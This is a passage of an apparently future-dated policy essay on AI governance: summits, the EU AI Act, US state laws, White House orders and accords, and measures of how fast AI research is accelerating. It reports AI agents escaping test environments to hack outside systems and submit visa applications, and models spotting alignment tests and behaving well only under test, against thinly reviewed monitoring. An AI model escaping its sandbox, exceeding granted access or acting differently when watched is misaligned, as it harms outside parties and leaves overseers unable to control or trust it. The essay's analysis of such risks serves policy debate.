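The Bletchley summit also produced the first major international declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries signed it, including the United States and China. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration's wording is the closest governments have come to the view that the worst outcome should guide policy, but it did not require signatories to limit anything.

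Later declarations put more emphasis on opportunity. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance argued for this change, and the United States did not sign the declaration. A year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, along with more than 80 other countries, including Britain, China, Russia and Iran. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the text as non-binding. Most of the declaration's seven themes concern access to AI, economic growth and skills, and it promotes voluntary, industry-led safety measures.

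At the summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back its benefits. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, took this to mean that the United States would not sign the summit's declaration. But the United States could sign without contradicting Kratsios, because the declaration gave no international body any power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued at the summit that AI does not stop at borders and that no country can fully understand its implications alone.

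Many governments have priorities other than preventing catastrophe. Before all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that in these, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The unequal distribution of computing power helps explain this. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. A country with almost no advanced AI may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of a system it could not build.

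China is offering those countries another forum. In July, 29 of them signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation, so it is not the kind of body that could enforce a ban on superintelligence.

### Laws that bind developers

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An official code of practice names four risks that companies should examine: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and chemical, biological,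 radiological and nuclear weapons.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Around the same time, according to Tanner and colleagues, the EU delayed by 16 months its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants. So the rules on less familiar dangers came into force before many of the rules on everyday ones.

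Two American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most advanced) will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

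New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California |
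| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

These definitions let legislators act without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A legislator who considers extinction absurd could still vote for California's SB 53, because its threshold is harm to 50 people. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both thought harm on about that scale was more likely than not by 2050.

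Both state laws rely mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the developer decides what the plan says. These requirements are close to the rules that Casper and colleagues recommend for producing evidence, and they leave developers free to build what they like. Some important evidence may still go unreported. In California, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escaped but hurt nobody.

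The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and in June 2026 members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The White House's proposal to Congress would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

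China is moving towards more regulation. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

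Neither the announcement nor the essay binds any company yet. The planned standards could fit any of the four views, depending on whether they require developers to test models, harden systems against attack or stop work when they cannot show that it is safe. The essay matters more to people who want an international halt, because they have to answer the objection that China would never take part. The essay is evidence that some Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but governments have often expressed alarm about a weapon while building it.

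### The American course from January 2025 to August 2026

The United States has so much of the world's AI computing power that its policy affects the danger more than any declaration could. That policy has changed direction since Trump returned to office. On 23 January 2025, he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, explains that the Trump administration saw AI as a race, mainly against China, and believed a hands-off policy would win it. Its July 2025 action plan called for removing regulations that slowed companies down.

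Two events in 2026 made the administration reconsider. In February, Anthropic insisted during contract talks that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". In April, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos was extremely good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would have them before long.

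Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026) cites media reports that earlier drafts gave the government longer to review new models, which worried some in the industry. Trump signed a reduced version in private on 2 June.

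This order gave three agencies 60 days to create a secret set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result would make a system a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers of such models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. It resembles an if-then commitment, except that a developer whose model crosses the threshold does not have to do anything. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should do during the 30 days, apart from deciding whether the model is covered.

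Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* prioritizes faster adoption but also requires reliable, controllable systems and a clear chain of command. Suppliers need permission to disable or change a system that American forces depend on. The administration was responding to predictions that AI might behave in ways commanders did not intend and that a company might decide how the military could use it.

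The government went beyond voluntary measures within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. In early August it finished the framework for reviewing models but kept it private, which makes it harder for small developers to prepare. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the secrecy had upset smaller AI companies.

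### AI agents that left their tests

By then the main worry included what AI agents might do on their own, as well as what hackers might do with AI. During 2026 three leading companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and reached other people's systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Meta reported an incident in August. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

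Nextgov, a news site for American officials, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

The number of reports doesn't show which company is most dangerous, because most of the reports came from the companies themselves. A company that looks carefully for problems and publishes what it finds will seem worse than one that does neither. Warnings may also come before the incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

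### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord therefore covers the advanced models that companies already have, rather than AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

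The accord has one page of text and sets out four layers of control:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions, both in training and in use. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
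- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it. In July 2023, the Biden administration also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, but it presented them as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

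In October, an official task force, the Super Intelligence Force, added some pressure by telling companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted this order. Two days after that article was published, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period (ending in mid-February 2027) for advising on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

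The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a set of dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

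These dates are easy to check, but a company could meet all of them without becoming safer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Chinese technology site IT之家, drawing on Semafor's report, notes in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover. Each company is also writing the standards its own auditor will judge it against.

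### Subpoenas, investigations and talks with China

Regulators have also responded using older legal powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can act without taking a view on p(doom) because it is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It needs to find out whether the companies misled customers or treated them unfairly, and it can compel the companies to hand over the evidence.

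On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. These would be an early trial of the powers the Commission gained in August. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like those in which the agents broke out. If they are right, a company would have fewer duties while testing an unreleased model than after selling it.

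Talks between the United States and China are less formal. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

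Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This makes the channel a robust policy, because it would be useful whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 50%.

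### For and against relying on voluntary promises

Supporters of the accord think AI companies are better placed than officials to control their models and have now agreed to do so. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, makes a more modest case for the June order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It accepts that people may disagree with the 30-day review period but calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point.

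Speed is probably the best argument for voluntary measures. The White House obtained signed promises within about two months of the first public reports of escaping agents. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026, by which time the technology had changed greatly. A law written in a hurry could also require the wrong controls for years, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Voluntary reviews can still teach officials how to run tests, which they will need to know if they later get compulsory powers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but notes that it created secret benchmarks and a review process, the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release.

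Critics reply that voluntary promises are not enough. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have. As with voluntary if-then commitments, commercial pressure could lead a company to narrow its auditor's task or ignore the findings. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start" and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. By contrast, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block anything, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

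Other critics think the government already has too much power over AI companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that after the export controls on Anthropic no company could safely refuse a request from the White House. The institute accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified, but objects that officials acted under unpublished rules, which a president could use to reward friends and punish critics. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

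Both criticisms object to the lack of published rules, though one group finds the system too weak and the other finds it too strong. Without such rules, a company can ignore the accord and an official can block a release without giving reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary intervention supports the same objection. The June order and the accord look mild by that test, but using export controls to withdraw a model from the public restricts people and bypasses normal lawmaking. Someone who opposes heavy regulation of AI could therefore prefer a limited law to the current system.

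Defenders of the accord can answer that Congress might take years to pass such a law, or might pass a bad one, and that the accord does not rule out legislation. They have less reason to keep the audit results private. The public already doubts the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Publishing the auditors' findings, with sensitive details removed, would require no predictions from the government and would let outsiders judge whether companies policing themselves had found real problems and whether any had delayed a model because of them.

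## Whether warning signs will come in time to act

The White House accord came about two months after the first public reports of escaping AI agents. That was quick for a government, but nobody knows how much time, if any, there would be to act after a more serious warning. The less time people expect to have, the more they tend to favour acting first over waiting for evidence.

Bengio and colleagues write that this evidence dilemma arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

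In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many companies and customers depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, by the time researchers had strong evidence that lead in petrol harmed children, refiners and carmakers had already designed their products around it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

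Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct after a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. With lead, the delay did harm, but late action still worked. The people most worried about AI think late action might not work at all.

### Gradual and sudden change

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to spread only as fast as people and institutions change. On this view, small harms would appear first, and officials could respond before they grew. Others expect AI to speed up AI research, so that its capabilities grow faster and faster inside a few companies. Irving fears that the most important safety disputes will then stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

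An invented example shows how much time governments could lose under the second possibility. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete currently takes four months to double, and a warning sign appears ten doublings before the danger. If every doubling takes four months, governments have 40 months to act. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, they have about 18 months. Even a danger a hundred doublings away would then arrive within 20 months, because the later doublings would take almost no time. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity would probably slow progress before then.

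Some dangers could also develop gradually and others suddenly. AI cannot put millions of people out of work until employers adopt it, and officials can watch that happen. But an AI agent can escape from a test before its developer has sold it to anyone, as an OpenAI agent did. Slow adoption by businesses is therefore reassuring about jobs but not about loss of control.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

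The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every 197 days since 2019.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon cannot do every job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and that the human times are for someone new to the project. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard in February, writing that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

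The measure also becomes less reliable as time horizons grow. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast seemed much too conservative. But METR had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been from about 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

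Outside checks support METR's trend more than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a model's time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, so the rapid growth around 2024 probably overstates how much the models improved.

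METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI still improved exponentially at some work, but was weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. But within a year, models had improved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it. AI's judgement matters for the prediction of sudden change because researchers need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running.

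### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track AI's share of AI research. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude models investigated how staff did them and graded how much of the work AI did.

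Apart from the problem of Claude grading itself, the rise from 1% to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose the average mark in a large class rises from 26 to 44, with a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 50. The share of students who pass rises from under 1% to about 27%, although the average has less than doubled. Similarly, many of Anthropic's tasks may have been just below the line between helping and leading.

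METR's estimate is more independent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. At the new rate, progress that used to take three years would take about 18 months, with a plausible range of 12 to 28.

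METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic has acknowledged that its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is more accurate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay found that the published data also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

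Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October figures deserve more weight than one remark, but they may not reflect the lab's most recent work.

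OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models. Developers begin building a language model by training it to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

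AI may not have caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. OpenAI's backlog cannot explain a change at Anthropic.

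Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Techkoll notes that two indexes of what finished models can do show no matching break in early 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

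Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use loss as a warning sign anyway. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This would be an if-then commitment whose warning sign appears before release. But o3 shows that a limit on loss alone could miss a large rise in ability, and companies held back by the limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning.

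There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and weaker evidence that it is doing so elsewhere. None of it shows that each doubling of the pace makes the next one faster, as in the invented example. A single doubling would halve the time governments have to respond, but a series of ever-faster doublings would keep reducing it.

### How quickly governments respond

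The table compares some official response times with how much AI's time horizon grows in the same amount of time. It assumes that time horizons double every 131 days, except in the last row, which uses the long-run figure of 197 days.

| From | To | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic reveals Mythos's hacking ability (April 2026) | Export controls force its withdrawal (12 June) | About 2 months | 1.4 times |
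| Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems (19 July 2026) | White House accord (29 September) | 72 days | 1.5 times |
| The same break-in | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors (31 December) | 165 days | 2.4 times |
| New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act (June 2025) | The act takes effect (January 2027) | About 19 months | 20 times |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act (April 2021) | The Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models (August 2026) | 5 years and 3 months | 900 times |

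By the time a law takes effect, AI systems may be very different from the ones its drafters had in mind, although a time horizon 20 times as long does not make AI 20 times as dangerous.

OpenAI's agents had started escaping in May, before the break-in on 19 July, a date dprkay takes from an OpenAI report. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry sometime that summer. The first official measure with a clear date was the accord, which is not binding. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) dates the first inquiry under the EU's AI Act to mid-October, nearly three months after the break-in.

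The commission's demands are binding, but they only require Anthropic and OpenAI to provide documents and testimony. By 5 December, 139 days after the break-in, neither the US federal government nor the EU had imposed a new binding safety duty in response to the incidents. Those 139 days are slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double. Developers already had duties under the AI Act and California's SB 53, which legislators had passed before anything went wrong.

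The fastest binding action, the export controls on Mythos, also relied on powers the government already had. A government can therefore respond within weeks if it has the legal authority, but may need years if it first has to pass a law. A delay of a few years may be acceptable if change is gradual, because the first harms will be small. But if change is sudden, officials will probably have only the powers they held when the warning came.

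The minister's option of requiring safeguards now and preparing for a halt depends on a timely warning. Passing the necessary law in advance would make it more likely that a warning leaves enough time to act, and it would not require predicting when the danger will arrive.

A warning is also useless if nobody has to respond to it. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had by June studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing. METR reached this conclusion before the Hugging Face attack, but Trump's June order on AI security dealt mainly with hacking ability.

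Companies may also miss warnings in their own records. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and people review only about 50 of them. Automated checks may handle most of the rest correctly, but people at the company would see a new kind of problem only if the system ranked it near the top.

### What would favour each view

Some observations over the next year or two could help officials tell gradual change from sudden change.

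| What to watch | Evidence for gradual change | Evidence for sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It falls more slowly again once the company has used up its backlog | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster |
| AI's research judgement | Models still cannot design tests that METR's staff find useful | METR regularly uses tests that AI designed |
| The pace of progress inside companies | It levels off because of human review or a shortage of computing power | Each doubling takes less time than the last at several companies |
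| Incidents | Serious ones follow many smaller ones of the same kind | A serious one involves a model that had shown no similar behaviour |

Incidents are the most direct evidence, but officials should not rely on them, because a disaster might come without smaller incidents before it. A lack of incidents in tests is also becoming less reassuring. METR's *Notes* describes a November study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test.

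The pace of research inside companies would probably give the earliest warning, but it is the sign outsiders know least about. Anthropic's account has changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, the company still believed its research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress had doubled.

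Governments could get some of this evidence now, because it is in the passages that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could read the full assessment in private, which would protect the company's secrets from competitors, and then decide whether they still had time to wait.
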